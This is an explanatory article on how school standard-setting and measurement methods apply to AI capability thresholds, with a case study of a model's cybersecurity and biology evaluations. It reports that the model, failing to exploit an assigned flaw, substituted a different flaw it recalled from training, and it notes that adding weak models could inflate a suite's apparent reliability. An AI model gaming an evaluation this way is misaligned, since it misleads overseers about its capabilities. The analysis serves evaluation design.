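Cizek and colleagues illustrate this with a language arts test worth 50 points. Twenty panelists made 360 ratings of 40 samples of work, with scores from 13 to 50. Their opinions overlapped a lot in the first round, and some scores attracted ratings of basic, proficient and advanced. For each boundary, a logistic curve describes how the chance of a rating at or above the higher level rises with the score:

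P(rated at or above the level) = 1 / (1 + exp(-s × (score - cut)))

The slope s measures how sharply the judges distinguish the two levels. A sample that scores exactly at the cut has a 0.50 chance of being rated at the higher level or above. In the example, the three cuts are at about 20, 29 and 39 points. If s were 0.5, a sample scoring 31 would have a 0.73 chance of being rated proficient or better.

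The first round shows only roughly where each cut belongs. Facilitators then drop samples that are far from any boundary and add more from the disputed areas. Feldberg (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles*, describes how Clark and colleagues did this for students with significant cognitive disabilities. Their judges first saw profiles at intervals of five mastered skills. If the judges disagreed most at around 40 skills, they next saw three profiles at every total from 37 to 43, or 21 profiles for that cut.

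A simpler approach is to average the scores of the samples in each level and put the cut halfway between neighbouring averages. The cut then depends on which samples the facilitators chose. Adding several outstanding proficient essays would raise the proficient average and therefore the cut, even if nobody had changed their mind about a borderline essay.

### Matching questions to level descriptors

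Ferrara and colleagues wanted to give teachers a task closer to their normal work than estimating probabilities. In item-descriptor matching (an "item" is a test question), a judge decides what knowledge and skills a question requires and which level descriptor they match best. The booklet again runs from easy to hard, but the judge doesn't have to imagine a borderline student.

The matches rarely switch cleanly from one level to the next. Usually a run of basic questions comes first, then a stretch in which basic and proficient alternate, then a run of proficient ones. The mixed stretch, called a threshold region, starts with the first question that matches the higher level and ends just before the first three in a row that do. The cut goes in this region, either where a judge sees the demands change or at a point calculated from the questions' difficulties.

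Ferrara and colleagues give an invented example with 46 pages and three cuts. The threshold regions cover pages 9–14, 20–21 and 33–38. Placing each cut at the midpoint of its region on the score scale gives cuts of 495.5, 504.5 and 516. A question worth several points has a separate page for each possible score, placed by how hard that score is to earn. For one three-point question in the example, a score of one matches basic, two matches proficient and three matches advanced. A single task with partial credit can therefore help place several cuts.

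The method needs questions on both sides of every boundary. Cognia (2023) lacked them at the lowest boundary of a science test for students with disabilities, which 21 panelists divided into four levels. Before the meeting, its content specialists matched each question to a level, and its statisticians fitted logistic curves to estimate where the cuts for Levels 3 and 4 should fall. They could not estimate the Level 2 cut this way because nobody had written any Level 1 questions. Instead, they used only the Level 2 questions to find the ability at which a student would get half of them right, after allowing for guessing. This is a sensible workaround, but it defines the lowest cut differently from the two above it.

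### Writing the questions to the levels

Embedded standard setting moves most of the judgement to the stage when the questions are written. Writers aim each question at a particular level, students take the test, and the cuts go where the intended levels best match the questions' actual difficulties. Lewis and Cook (2020) argue in *Embedded Standard Setting* that careful test design makes traditional standard setting "redundant at best and contradictory at worst". Lewis helped invent the bookmark method, which is one of those traditional methods.

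A simple version counts mismatches. Suppose the question writers in the bookmark example aimed questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 at basic or below, and questions 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 at proficient or above. Placing the proficient cut between questions 6 and 7 gives one mismatch, because question 4 is easier than its writer intended. Every other position gives at least two. The best cut is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9, and somebody should review question 4. Repeating the count at the other boundaries gives the other cuts.

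An algorithm will find a best position for each cut even if the question writers guessed the intended levels, so the test developer has to check that those levels predict difficulty. The usual check is a correlation, but Kim and Cai (2025), in *Embedding Embedded Standard Setting*, note that a correlation also depends on irrelevant things, such as how many levels there are and how the questions are spread among them. They instead estimated the effect of the intended level on difficulty within the item response model. On an English test for learners with the most significant cognitive disabilities, the writers' intended levels predicted difficulty well.

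### How one cut influences another

The panel that rated 101 mathematics questions always set the basic cut first, then proficient, then advanced. Six of the twelve panelists had questions sorted into groups of similar difficulty. In the first round, the standard error of their basic cut was 0.040, or about four questions on this test, much higher than for their other cuts. A standard error is roughly how far the cut would typically move if a similar panel repeated the work. By the third round, the basic cut's standard error had fallen to 0.013. Some panelists said the workload was heavy at first but they got used to it.

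This looks like an order effect, but everyone started with the lowest cut, so the lowest level itself could equally have caused the trouble. Having half the panel start with "advanced" would separate the two explanations. Until someone tries that, a full practice round before the first real ratings is an easy precaution.

One judge's cuts are also unlikely to be independent of each other. A strict judge will tend to put all three high. This makes the width of a level more reliable than its position, because strictness cancels out when one cut is subtracted from another. If judges' cuts vary equally at two levels and have a correlation of r, then:

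standard error of the width = standard error of one cut × √(2 × (1 - r))

Suppose 16 judges differ with a standard deviation of 0.40 at each level. The standard error of each average cut is 0.40/√16, or 0.10. If r is 0.75, the standard error of the width is 0.07, compared with 0.14 if the cuts were independent. But an unusually lenient panel will set all three cuts too low, and this error can't be detected from the spacing between them.

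Judges also adapt to the material they see. Feldberg asked five panels of experts to sort profiles of fourth-grade mathematics students into levels. Changing the number or variety of profiles made little difference, but showing a panel a different part of the range moved its cuts. Clauser and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments Made in Bookmark Standard Setting*, found that bookmarks also moved when they varied the difficulty of the booklets. If judges had a fixed standard in mind, neither the range nor the difficulty should have mattered. They seem to partly divide up the material in front of them, which is a serious problem for any method that relies on judges having an absolute standard.

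### Where judges disagree most

The evidence is mixed on whether judges disagree most about the highest and lowest levels, where they have seen the fewest students. In the final round of the mathematics study, the cuts set by panelists with grouped questions had standard errors of 0.013 for basic, 0.018 for proficient and 0.016 for advanced, so the middle cut was the least certain. For the other half of the panel, all three standard errors were about 0.017. A separate analysis of Angoff ratings and a relative of the bookmark method found that biases were more of a concern at the basic cut, especially in early rounds.

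Ferrara and colleagues report two cuts for several high school examinations in 2007. In biology, the range of judges' basic cuts shrank from 17 pages to 2 between the first and second rounds, while the proficient range shrank only from 17 to 12. In environmental science, the basic range fell from 19 pages to 12 and the proficient range from 22 to 11. They treat this convergence as evidence that the method works. It does show that discussion brings people together, but people who spend two days in a room will often converge whether or not the method works. At an earlier workshop, the facilitators told the panelists they wanted some convergence.

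Pages are also a poor measure of disagreement. In the invented 46-page example, the first eight pages span 28 points on the score scale and the last eight span 3. Markers spread widely across the last pages could therefore represent almost the same cut score.

In 2017, South Carolina needed a new cut within its lowest reading level because a law required the weakest third-graders to repeat the year unless they qualified for an exemption. According to Data Recognition Corporation's *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report*, 25 panelists placed bookmarks in a booklet of 49 questions, using a criterion of 0.50. The median bookmark moved from page 12 to page 10 and then to page 6. The first move lowered the cut by only 0.01 logits, since questions 10 and 12 are almost equally difficult, but the second lowered it by 0.31. Individual panelists' bookmarks ranged from page 2 to page 16 at first,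 and from page 5 to page 11 at the end.

The large drop came after the panelists had seen how many children would fall below the cut and had heard the other tables' reasons. They may have been reluctant to hold so many children back, or the other tables may have persuaded them. The final cut put 5.3 per cent of students in the new lowest level.

Panelists sometimes disagree about a cut because they disagree about what should happen to the people who score below it. Katz's *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* describes a 2005 study in which Ferdous and Plake interviewed panelists in groups. All of them said they had paid attention to the level descriptors, but those who set the lowest cuts said they had also thought about the requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act.

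### Cuts that cross or bunch together

If every judge's own cuts are in order, the panel's averages and medians will be too. Facilitators can therefore prevent most crossing by using a form that keeps each judge's cuts in order. On the form that Ferrara and colleagues use, judges record where each level and threshold region begins and ends, and each region has to come after the level below it.

Cuts are more likely to cross when separate panels set them, or when analysts fit a separate curve to each boundary. Two logistic curves with different slopes always meet somewhere. Past that point, the model predicts that more judges will rate a piece of work "advanced" than "proficient or better", which is impossible. Using the same slope for every boundary removes the problem, but assumes that judges distinguish all neighbouring levels equally sharply.

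Bunching is harder to deal with because it may reflect a real problem with the test or the descriptors. If the proficient and advanced cuts are two points apart, the test may have too few questions in that range, or the two descriptors may describe nearly the same student. Adding questions can fix the first problem, and South Carolina's booklet included some from an older test to fill gaps in difficulty. To fix the second, the state should rewrite the descriptors or merge the levels. Even if the panel has done its job well, levels can be too narrow for a test to tell apart reliably because of measurement error.

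The body that makes the final decision can also move a cut. Cognia lists policy adjustments to the Level 2 cuts, which had the weakest support from the questions, among the work done after its meeting.

### English examinations: judge some boundaries, calculate the rest

English exam boards avoid much of this trouble by judging only some of the boundaries. GCSEs, the exams that most students in England take at 16, have grades from 9 down to 1. The boards set the minimum marks for grades 7, 4 and 1 using senior examiners' judgement of students' scripts and statistical predictions based on how the year group did in earlier tests. They then space the boundaries for the grades in between evenly.

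Suppose an exam is worth 200 marks, and grade 7 starts at 134, grade 4 at 86 and grade 1 at 20. The 48 marks between grades 4 and 7 divide into three steps of 16, so grade 5 starts at 102 and grade 6 at 118. The 66 marks between grades 1 and 4 divide into three steps of 22, so grade 2 starts at 42 and grade 3 at 64.

Grade 9 had its own formula when the scale was introduced. Among students with at least a 7, the percentage who should get a 9 was 7 plus half the percentage of all students who reached grade 7. If 20 per cent of students reached grade 7, then 17 per cent of those, or 3.4 per cent of all students, would get a 9. If that put the grade 9 boundary at 166 marks, grade 8 would start at 150, halfway between that and the grade 7 boundary of 134. In A levels, taken at 18, the boundaries for grades B, C and D are similarly spaced evenly between those for A and E.

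Calculated boundaries can't cross, and they bunch together only if the judged boundaries do. They also save examiners a great deal of time. But the grade 5 boundary is set a third of the way between those of two other grades, so nobody has decided what a grade 5 student can do, and an equal number of marks need not represent an equal difference in ability. The government nevertheless relies heavily on this calculated boundary, calling grade 5 a "strong pass" and using it to compare schools.

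### What an AI evaluation suite would need

Angoff ratings require the least from the test suite. Judges need the tasks and a description of a borderline model at each threshold, and they can start before any model has attempted the tasks, which is useful for a threshold that no model has reached. But teachers make these ratings poorly even for students they know, and nobody has observed a model that only just qualifies for Anthropic's upper weapons threshold.

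To use bookmarks, the developer has to know how difficult the tasks are, which requires results from many test takers of different ability. The developer also needs tasks harder than the highest cut. In the ten-question example, the advanced cut of 2.61 is just above the difficulty of the hardest question, so the test could not measure how far beyond the cut a student was. The criterion also matters more than it does in school, because someone misusing a model can usually try again. At a 0.50 chance per attempt, four independent attempts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, so a criterion of 0.67 is hard to defend where an attacker can recognise a success.

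Body of Work would suit long tasks, such as planning an experiment or attacking a simulated network. Judges would read complete records of what models did, without knowing which model produced each one. The suite would have to produce several records close to each boundary, but there may be none above the highest threshold. Work by human experts could fill some of that gap. Feldberg's result suggests that judges who see only the work of today's models may place the top cut too close to what those models can do.

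Item-descriptor matching depends on descriptors that name abilities a task can require. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds come fairly close to meeting this condition, since a specialist could say whether a task involves a known kind of weapon or a new one, and how much expertise it takes. The automated research threshold does not meet it, because no single task requires a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

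Embedded standard setting needs the most preparation. A developer would have to assign every task to a capability tier when writing it, and write tasks for tiers that no model had reached. It would then have a tested set of tasks ready for the next threshold, and could find out early if its tiers were wrong. If models did as well on the upper tier's tasks as on the lower tier's, there would be no sensible place to put the cut. That could easily happen, because models may not acquire abilities in order of how alarming people find them.

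The English approach might suit alert thresholds. A developer could set two capability thresholds by careful judgment and put an alert at a fixed fraction of the distance between them. An alert only has to trigger a closer look, so it matters much less that nobody has described what a model at exactly that point can do.

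## How many levels a test can tell apart

An alert threshold between two capability thresholds is only useful if the evaluation suite can distinguish the three points. Standard-setting methods don't guarantee this. A panel can put ten bookmarks in a booklet almost as easily as three, but every score contains some error, and the closer the cuts are, the more often that error puts a test taker in the wrong level.

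### The chance of landing in the right level

A student with a given true ability will score a little higher on some days and a little lower on others. Rudner (2005), in *Expected Classification Accuracy*, assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution centred on the true ability, with a standard deviation equal to the test's standard error at that point. The chance that the student's score falls between two cuts is then:

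P(between the cuts) = Φ((upper cut - ability) / standard error) - Φ((lower cut - ability) / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The top level has no upper cut, so its first term is 1, and the bottom level has no lower cut, so its second term is 0.

Suppose the standard error is 0.4 and a student's ability is exactly midway between two cuts that are 1.0 apart. Each cut is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, standard errors away, so the student's chance of landing in the right level is Φ(1.25) − Φ(−1.25) = 0.894 − 0.106, or about 79 per cent. If the state adds levels until the cuts are 0.5 apart, each cut is only 0.625 standard errors away and the chance drops to 47 per cent.

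A test is least likely to put a student in the wrong level when the student is midway between two cuts. For a student right at a cut, the chance of an error is about 50 per cent however good the test is. The last column of the table therefore averages the chance of an error over students spread evenly across the level. All the figures assume a standard error of 0.4 and neighbouring levels of equal width.

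| Distance between cuts | Midway student: right level | Midway student: neighbouring level | Midway student: two or more levels off | Average student: right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 21% | under 0.1% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 44% |

Narrower levels make errors larger and more frequent. With cuts 1.0 apart, a student midway between two cuts is almost never placed two levels too high or too low, but with cuts 0.5 apart, this happens about once in 16 tests. For AI, a two-level error could mean releasing a model with safeguards designed for a far weaker model.

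Classification accuracy is the share of test takers whose assigned level matches their true ability. Ofqual's *Classification Accuracy in Results from Key Stage 2 National Curriculum Tests* (2011) recommends it as the measure of reliability when a programme reports levels instead of scores. Nobody can observe true ability, so programmes have to estimate accuracy. Rudner's formula suits tests scored on the ability scale. Lee's *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (2008) gives a different calculation for tests scored by adding up points.

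Classification consistency is the share of test takers who would get the same level on two equivalent tests, whether or not that level is right. It is usually lower than accuracy because both scores contain error. A student midway between two cuts 1.0 apart has a 79 per cent chance of getting the right level on each test, but only a 64 per cent chance of getting the same level on both.

A developer can estimate consistency more easily than a school can, because a model can take a test many times without getting tired or remembering the questions. But repeated runs don't establish accuracy, because a test suite can give the same wrong result every time.

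### What each extra level costs

Ercikan and Julian measured the cost of extra levels in 2002 by simulating students on ten tests with reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.93. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers. They sorted the students into two, three, four or five levels and compared the results with the students' true levels. One extra level reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent on average, and three extra levels reduced it by 20 to 30 per cent. Ercikan (2006), in *Examining Guidelines for Developing Accurate Proficiency Level Scores*, lists the minimum reliability that a programme would need:

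| Desired accuracy | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.95 | Unlikely at any reliability | Unlikely at any reliability |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Unlikely at any reliability |
| 70% | – | – | 0.80 | 0.90 |

These figures are a rule of thumb for planning a test, and they ignore the distance between cuts. Ercikan checked them against six three-level tests in British Columbia with reliabilities from 0.84 to 0.88. The rule predicted accuracy between 80 and 90 per cent, and a separate statistical estimate gave 77 to 86 per cent. Only fourth-grade reading fell below the predicted range. Its two cuts were the closest of the six tests, at 14 points apart, compared with 22 in numeracy.

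Another approach counts how many distinct levels a test can support. Fisher (1992), in *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, takes the useful range of ability as four standard deviations, adds one standard error, and divides the total into levels three standard errors apart:

number of levels = (4G + 1) / 3

G is the standard deviation of true abilities divided by the standard error. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the standard error is 0.4, G is 2.5 and the formula gives 3.7, or three full levels. A reliability of 0.80 supports three levels and 0.90 supports four.

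In Ercikan's table, a test with four levels and a reliability of 0.90 has an accuracy between 70 and 80 per cent. A test can therefore support four levels in Fisher's sense and still put one student in four in the wrong level. Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, is slightly more cautious, suggesting three or four levels at 0.90 and two or three at 0.80.

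Fisher also warns that reliability depends on who takes the test. An AI developer could therefore make a suite look better by adding old, weak models to the sample. If that doubled the standard deviation of ability to 2, G would rise to 5 and the formula would give seven levels, but the suite would be no better at separating this year's best model from last year's.

Results from state tests roughly fit these rules. Mulolli, Fan and Dickinson (2025) estimated the accuracy of Kentucky's four-level 2025 tests in *The Accuracy of Students’ Novice, Apprentice, Proficient, and Distinguished Classifications*. Average accuracy by grade and subject ranged from about 73 to 80 per cent. One form of the third-grade reading test put 77 per cent of students in the right level. Nearly all the others were one level off, and fewer than 0.1 per cent were off by two or more. With only the proficient cut, accuracy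 on the same test would have been 92 per cent, so the other two cuts accounted for about two-thirds of the errors.

Kentucky has also shortened its tests over the years, and Mulolli and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy. In seventh-grade mathematics, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in 2019 to 73 per cent in 2025. On one form, fewer than half of the students who truly belonged in the second-lowest level were placed in it.

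Tests are less accurate when they place students in a middle level, because those students may belong in the level above or the level below. Smarter Balanced, which provides tests for several American states, reports overall classification accuracy of about 80 to 86 per cent for 2023–24 in *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*. In fourth-grade English, 92 per cent of the students placed in the lowest level belonged there, compared with 68 per cent in the level above. In one of the chapter's examples, a student scored 2606 in mathematics, with a standard error of 31, and was placed in level 2. She had a 74 per cent chance of belonging there and a 24 per cent chance of belonging in level 3.

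To reduce the error in each student's score, a programme needs more questions of the right difficulty. Testing more students doesn't help. Gotzmann (2011), in *Comparison of Vertical Scaling Methods in the Context of NCLB*, simulated tests for grades 3 to 8 and found that doubling the sample from 1,500 to 3,000 students had no apparent effect. In reading, accuracy fell markedly in the higher grades when scores bunched towards the top.

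### Test information and ceilings

A question reveals most about a test taker who has an even chance of getting it right. Under the one-parameter model, where P is the chance of success, the information from one question and the standard error of the whole test are:

information = P × (1 - P)

standard error = 1 / √(sum of the information from all questions)

A question that a student has an even chance of answering correctly (P = 0.5) contributes 0.25 to the test's information. Twenty-five such questions contribute 6.25, which gives a standard error of 0.4 logits. Halving that to 0.2 takes 100 questions. For a student whose ability is 3 logits above the difficulty of the same 25 questions, P is 0.95 and each question contributes only 0.045, so the standard error rises to 0.94.

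Smarter Balanced uses a computer to choose questions that suit each student, but its question pool is hard for the weakest students. In high school mathematics, the average standard error was 45 points for the lowest-scoring tenth of students and 23 points for the second-highest tenth.

Rudner's main example, a ten-question reading test from Maryland, had the opposite problem. It had five levels and an estimated overall accuracy of 81 per cent. The standard errors were 11 and 12 points at the cuts of 490 and 530, but 26 and 57 points at the cuts of 580 and 620. The cuts in each pair are 40 points apart. If the standard error changes steadily between them, a student midway between the lower pair has a 92 per cent chance of being placed in the right level, compared with 37 per cent for a student midway between the upper pair. This has little effect on the overall accuracy because only about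 1 per cent of students truly belonged in the top two levels.

Maryland's testing agency reported only group results because it recognised that individual scores were not accurate enough. Errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the reported share of students at each level was within half a percentage point of the true share. A developer deciding whether to release one model can't rely on errors cancelling out.

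A test may be unable to tell apart students at the top of the scale. If all 25 questions have a difficulty of 0, a student with an ability of 3 has a 30 per cent chance of a perfect score, and a student with an ability of 7 has a 98 per cent chance. A perfect score is good evidence that a student is not weak, but it sets no upper limit on the student's ability. If the state placed cuts at 4 and 6, it could not tell from a perfect score whether the student had passed both, one or neither.

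### Astra's perfect score

OpenAI reached this kind of ceiling with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has classified as Critical in cybersecurity. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets five attempts at each flaw and can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

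The scoring makes it easier to get close to the maximum score, because one complete success in five attempts earns full credit. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded half the time on every flaw would have an expected score of at least 97 per cent.

Astra may also have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore thinks the score may be inflated.

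To make the test fairer, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that all became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to noze, Astra scored 39 per cent on this version and Sol 11.5 per cent. The drop from 100 to 39 does not measure contamination, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code, without the partial credit that ExploitBench gives. But both models score well below the maximum on the new version, so it can again measure the difference between them.

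Even a perfect score on ExploitBench could not have shown that Astra was Critical. One way to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, but ExploitBench provides a description of each flaw and the code that fixes it. OpenAI had also retired the two tests it used for the High level because its models had become too good at them.

The most direct evidence came from experts at OpenAI, who gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

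These results show that Astra can break into at least some hardened systems by itself. The definition refers to "many" such systems without giving a number, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a few targets. Outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 attacks against real software and hardware, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it succeeded at 86, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

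Neither model solved any of the seven tasks in Irregular's Elite group. This is weak evidence about the top of the scale, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each task would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time. Irregular had grouped the tasks by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy tasks, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones. A developer that put a cut score between Medium and Hard would have had trouble explaining what it separated.

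OpenAI's biology tests are closer to what a measurement specialist would recommend, because the company uses separate tests for High and Critical. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four High tests and on none of the four Critical ones. The Critical tests also leave plenty of room for higher scores. On one that involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says thresholds for these tests are difficult to set, and it based the 0.60 threshold partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

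The formulas leave out the error caused by refusals, which affected a High test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 63 per cent of the 60 questions correctly and refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent, above the threshold of 80. The sampling error on 60 questions is about 5 percentage points, so the treatment of refusals affected the score far more than chance did. Adding questions would not solve this, but testing a version of the model trained not to refuse would help. OpenAI uses such versions in its Critical biology tests.

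### Choosing tiers and tasks together

A developer should choose the number and spacing of tiers while designing the evaluation suite. Ercikan advises test designers to put cut scores where the test is most precise and as far apart as possible, while also considering what students at each level should be able to do. For AI, the developer should start with the abilities that would be dangerous and write tasks around those points, rather than move a biological weapons threshold to where it happens to have good tests.

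Fisher's spacing of three standard errors gives a rough idea of the work involved. If a suite has n tasks that a model near the cut would pass half the time, its standard error there is 2/√n. For cuts that are a distance d apart, this means:

n ≥ 36 / d²

Cuts 1.0 apart need at least 36 tasks of suitable difficulty around each cut, and cuts 0.5 apart need at least 144. A set of 20 tasks, like OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, could support cuts no closer than about 1.3 apart. At that distance, a model at the upper cut would pass 79 per cent of the time on tasks that a model at the lower cut passes half the time.

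These are minimums, since they assume that every task is at the right difficulty and that success on one task is independent of success on another. Repeating the same 20 tasks would reduce the effect of luck in the attempts, but not in the developer's choice of tasks. If a developer can't write enough good tasks, it can merge the tiers or rely more on other evidence, such as expert assessments.

Merging tiers may be the wrong choice, though, because capability tiers exist to trigger safeguards. Two abilities might need different safeguards even if they are too close for any affordable test to separate. A hospital would not treat two diseases the same way just because its blood test often confused them. On this view, the number of tiers should depend on the dangers, and the quality of the tests should affect only how confidently a developer can use the tiers.

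This is a good reason not to set the tiers by the tests alone, but a developer still has to act on an uncertain score. Suppose it will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a model whose true level is exactly at the upper threshold. With a standard error of 0.4, it has to apply the upper tier's safeguards to any model that scores above that threshold or less than 0.66 below it. If the lower threshold is 1.0 below the upper one, models that score up to 0.34 above the lower threshold get only the lower tier's safeguards. If the thresholds are 0.5 apart, every model that scores above the lower threshold gets the upper tier's safeguards.

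The developer can still keep both tiers on paper, and better evidence may later let it move a model down. In the meantime, it has to apply the stronger protection, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it announced that the model was Critical.

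## Putting tests of different difficulty on one scale

OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench again distinguished between the company's models, but its scores had no clear relation to those on the old test. Schools have the same problem every year. A fourth-grader who gets 12 questions out of 20 right may well know more than a third-grader who gets 14 right, because her test is harder, but the raw scores don't show how much more. Testing programmes find out by linking the tests, which means relating their scores through shared tasks or shared test takers. Linking the tests for a series of grades produces a vertical scale. AI researchers have recently built scales on the same principle, and Anthropic uses one as evidence about its automated research threshold.

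### Anchor tasks and the shift

The zero point of an item response scale is arbitrary, and the software usually puts it at the average ability of whoever took the test. If a state analyses its third-grade and fourth-grade tests separately, both groups have an average ability of 0. A question that appears on both tests gets a lower difficulty on the fourth-grade scale, because the average fourth-grader finds it easier than the average third-grader does.

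The state puts some questions on both tests deliberately, as anchor tasks. An anchor is the same question wherever it appears, so the difference between its two difficulties shows how far apart the scales are. Under the one-parameter model, the scales differ only by a constant shift:

shift = average anchor difficulty on the new scale - average anchor difficulty on the old scale

cut on the new scale = cut on the old scale + shift

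In the table, the old scale comes from the third-grade test and the new one from the fourth-grade test. The numbers are invented.

| Anchor question | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.8 | -1.3 | -0.5 |
| B | -0.2 | -0.8 | -0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | -0.2 | -0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | -0.5 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.7 | -0.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | -0.3 | -0.5 |

The anchors average 0.2 on the old scale and -0.3 on the new one, so the shift is -0.5, and a cut at 1.1 on the old scale becomes 0.6 on the new one. The standard stays the same because the cut is 0.9 above the average anchor on both scales. A student exactly at the cut therefore has a 71 per cent chance of answering an average anchor correctly on either scale.

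The shift also measures growth. Each scale has its zero at its own group's average, so the average fourth-grader is 0.5 logits ahead of the average third-grader. The difficulties of questions B and C changed by slightly different amounts, which is normal because they are only estimates. If the questions also differ in discrimination, the new scale may be stretched as well as shifted, in which case the state has to multiply the old cut by a constant before adding the shift.

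### Linking four grades

In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated 1,000 students in each of grades 3 to 6. Every student answered 20 questions, and neighbouring grades shared ten questions. Because he chose the students' true abilities, he could check how well two linking methods recovered them.

The first method is separate calibration, which means estimating the difficulties of the questions from students' answers separately for each grade. The anchors then give a shift for each pair of neighbouring grades. Briggs added 0.82 to move a fourth-grader's score onto the third-grade scale, 0.57 to move from grade 5 to grade 4, and 0.40 to move from grade 6 to grade 5. Moving a sixth-grader's score onto the third-grade scale therefore takes all three shifts, or about 1.79.

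Joint calibration puts all 4,000 students and 50 questions in one table, 60 per cent of which is blank because no student took every question. The software estimates difficulty and ability together, treating each question as equally difficult in every grade but letting average ability differ between grades.

| Grade | True average | Average, separate calibration | Average, joint calibration | Spread, separate calibration | Spread, joint calibration |
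|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.828 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.384 | 1.380 | 0.912 | 1.015 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.785 | 1.781 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

Both methods put every average within 0.02 of the truth. The standard deviations, which should all be 1, differ more. For separate calibration, Briggs calculated the standard deviation from students' individual scores, which the software pulls towards the group average to allow for error. This makes the standard deviation too small, which would distort impact data. If a cut is 1.0 above the fourth-grade average, about 16 per cent of students are really above it, but a standard deviation of 0.828 implies only 11 per cent.

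Vertical scales are older than item response theory. In 1925 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to link groups using only the share of each group that answered each shared question correctly. Briggs tried this on another simulated pair of grades, whose averages were 0.8 logits apart, and got a difference of 0.34. The results differ because the scales use different units, not because Thurstone's method is wrong, so you can't move a cut from one scale to the other by a simple shift.

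### What breaks a vertical scale

A simulation can be designed so that every question measures the same ability, but in real schools, third-grade mathematics may be mostly arithmetic, while later grades add geometry and algebra. Reckase (2010), in *Study of Best Practices for Vertical Scaling and Standard Setting*, reviewed the evidence for Florida and found that linking works reasonably well if tests for neighbouring grades give similar weight to each topic, but badly if the weights change a lot. Reading probably changes least from grade to grade.

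Reckase recommends that anchor questions cover the content of both grades and make up at least a fifth of each test. Leaving out hard upper-grade questions because many younger students will only guess at them makes the scale underestimate how much students learn between grades. The one-parameter model does not account for guessing, which is one reason Reckase prefers a three-parameter model.

Linking two tests well on one scale doesn't make them interchangeable. A fifth-grader and a sixth-grader can have the same score on the vertical scale even though one of their tests was much more precise. For this reason, measurement specialists have largely stopped using the older name "vertical equating".

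**Different methods give different scales.** In one of the simulations that Reckase reviews, three linking methods gave similar results, but studies of real tests have found differences. With data from Colorado, the three-parameter model showed more growth from year to year than the one-parameter model, and more variation within each grade. Another study compared joint calibration with a method that links blocks of grades, and the results differed more in mathematics than in reading. The choice of software can also affect the scale. Two programs gave very different results for the same simulated vocabulary test until researchers changed the default settings and made both programs search longer for the best fit.

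The usual design links each grade only to its neighbours. Tong and Kolen found that giving all grades one common test recovered simulated growth better, while the neighbour-to-neighbour chain tended to underestimate it. But a common test is practical only if the same questions suit every grade. Reckase called his attempts to draw consistent recommendations from this literature "frustrating". If a state reports a 40-point gain between two grades, the size of that gain depends partly on the state's choice of method, as does the distance between the two grades' cuts. A state can smooth its cuts across grades without a common scale, which avoids some of these problems.

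**Errors build up along a chain.** If each link has an independent random error of the same size, then:

standard error of the chain = standard error of one link × √(number of links)

Suppose the anchors' individual differences vary around the true shift with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten anchors, the standard error of one link is 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. Over nine links, the standard error grows to 0.28, more than half the distance between two cuts that are 0.5 apart. In Briggs's simulation, the first shift was 0.016 too large and the second 0.033 too small, so the errors partly cancelled. Errors in the same direction add up, so if every link underestimates growth by 0.1, nine links underestimate it by 0.9.

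**Anchors become known.** Suppose someone posts question E online, and this makes it 1.0 easier in fourth grade than it should be. Its new difficulty is -0.3 instead of 0.7, the average of the new difficulties falls to -0.5, and the shift becomes -0.7. The cut score is then 0.4 instead of 0.6, so some students who have not reached the old standard now pass.

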